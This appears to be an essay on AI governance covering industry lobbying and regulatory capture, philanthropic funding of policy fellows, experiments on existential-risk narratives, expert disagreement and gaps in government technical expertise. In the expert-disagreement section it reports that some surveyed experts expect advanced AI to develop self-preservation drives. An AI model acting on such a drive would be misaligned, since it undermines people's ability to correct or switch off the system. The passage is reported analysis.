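AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, so officials have good reason to consult them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that regulatory capture can begin this way, when policymakers recognise their own ignorance and seek advice from the companies they may have to regulate. In July 2023 Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised Congress to ask of every company proposal, "What will it mean for their profits?" (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023)).

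Companies can afford to keep in touch with lawmakers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in one year, and that Meta alone spent $26 million. It argues that company-funded briefings fill a vacuum left by Congress's lack of technical knowledge. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. Those companies were lobbying Congress at the time to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

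The best data show that companies do not overwhelm regulators with research. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs.

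This doesn't rule out capture by industry. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more legal and government sources than the companies themselves. Tran and colleagues suspect that the companies make assertions and leave the associations to supply the documents. They also point out that industry has other channels, including lobbying and testimony. Citation counts also don't show which comments officials acted on. In earlier work that Tran and colleagues describe, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text of a rule.

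The claim that companies gained rules that suit them is strongest for testing. People from three companies helped design it, and it became a voluntary system in which developers control access and release. But the paper that company researchers helped write went further than governments did, even suggesting that a regulator might have to approve risky training. Policymakers' reluctance to legislate seems to have weakened the idea more than the companies' original design did. Companies can also want sensible rules, so the fact that a rule matches a company's wishes doesn't prove capture, as Tran and colleagues note, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter.

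### The argument about donors

Other critics object to the advisers' funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded RAND's AI work and is one of GovAI's donors. It also helped create Horizon's fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the class of 2022. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500 million. The Washington Examiner reports that he transferred the stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

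Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks fellows should not work on policies their funder has an interest in. Horizon replies that its program has no policy agenda of its own and that it chooses fellows without regard to ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

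Both statements can be true. A foundation can shape the advice that offices receive by choosing which kinds of expertise to fund, without telling fellows what to write. A senator's office that gets a free specialist in biological weapons is likely to hear more about biological weapons. The donors' best defence is that government badly needed the expertise and hardly anyone else was paying for it. Critics could remedy the imbalance by funding fellows who study discrimination or labour, which would be better than leaving the offices without fellows.

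The critics' larger charge is that this money steered policy towards remote dangers and away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint from *Nature*'s editors, who in 2023 called talk of extinction unconstructive fearmongering. Some contributors to the International AI Safety Report share part of the concern. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton complains of a "drastic shift" from evidence to speculation about existential risk. He also worries that companies will take more risks if governments disavow safety altogether.

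### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from AI's present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how much they would matter.

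The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

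The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. But while participants could worry about both at once, governments have to divide limited staff and legislative time between them. Testing the charge on governments would require comparing their budgets, staff and legislation before and after they took up catastrophic risk.

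The evidence is mixed on whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces work on present harms. Britain's AI institute dropped its work on bias in 2025, though perhaps partly to please Washington. In the EU, by contrast, advocates on both issues wanted the same amendment, and most of Schumer's forums in the US Senate were about subjects other than catastrophe. The new institutes did devote a large share of their attention to catastrophic risk, but it's unclear whether ministers would otherwise have spent the money on present harms.

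### When experts disagree

Officials who ask experts for a consensus on AI catastrophe will not get one. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. More knowledge might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read the research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with different goals will seek similar things, such as resources. Only about 10% of those invited answered the survey, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

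The answers also depend on the question. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated. A minister could therefore get opposite impressions from a campaigner and a lobbyist who both quoted Field accurately.

Janjeva and colleagues contrast this with climate science, where most experts agree on the main risks even if they dispute the remedies. They feared that disagreement about AI would stall useful measures and let the loudest voices, often in industry, set the agenda. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) likewise lists a cohesive coalition among the conditions that help experts persuade officials, along with access, credibility and early involvement.

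Disagreement among experts did not stop Britain from acting in 2023, when a well-connected group arrived early with a practical proposal. It seems to have affected the strength of measures more than whether governments acted. People who disagree about extinction can still support tests and incident reports, because both sides want the information these produce. A limit on what companies may build requires somebody to decide how much danger is too much, and a minister can always find an eminent scientist who thinks the limit is unnecessary.

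### When a government lacks its own experts

In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members independent technical advice. Members who now want an explanation of a frontier model often get one from a company or an advocacy group. The executive branch has a similar problem. The warning that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 came from Amazon, not from the government's own testers.

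Sidelining experts can do damage even if they keep their jobs. CAISSI no longer publishes its safety reports, so Congress can't tell whether the White House is following the testers' advice. Officials who heard only General Groves's 1945 estimate of Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb had no way to tell that he was wrong.

Britain has done better, though hiring remains difficult. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists and that slow security clearance can shut out experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. A foreign researcher who understands a model's behaviour may therefore be unable to discuss it in the classified meeting where officials decide what to do. AISI has permission to hire some specialists faster, and a course that Wallich helped develop there has trained more than 400 civil servants.
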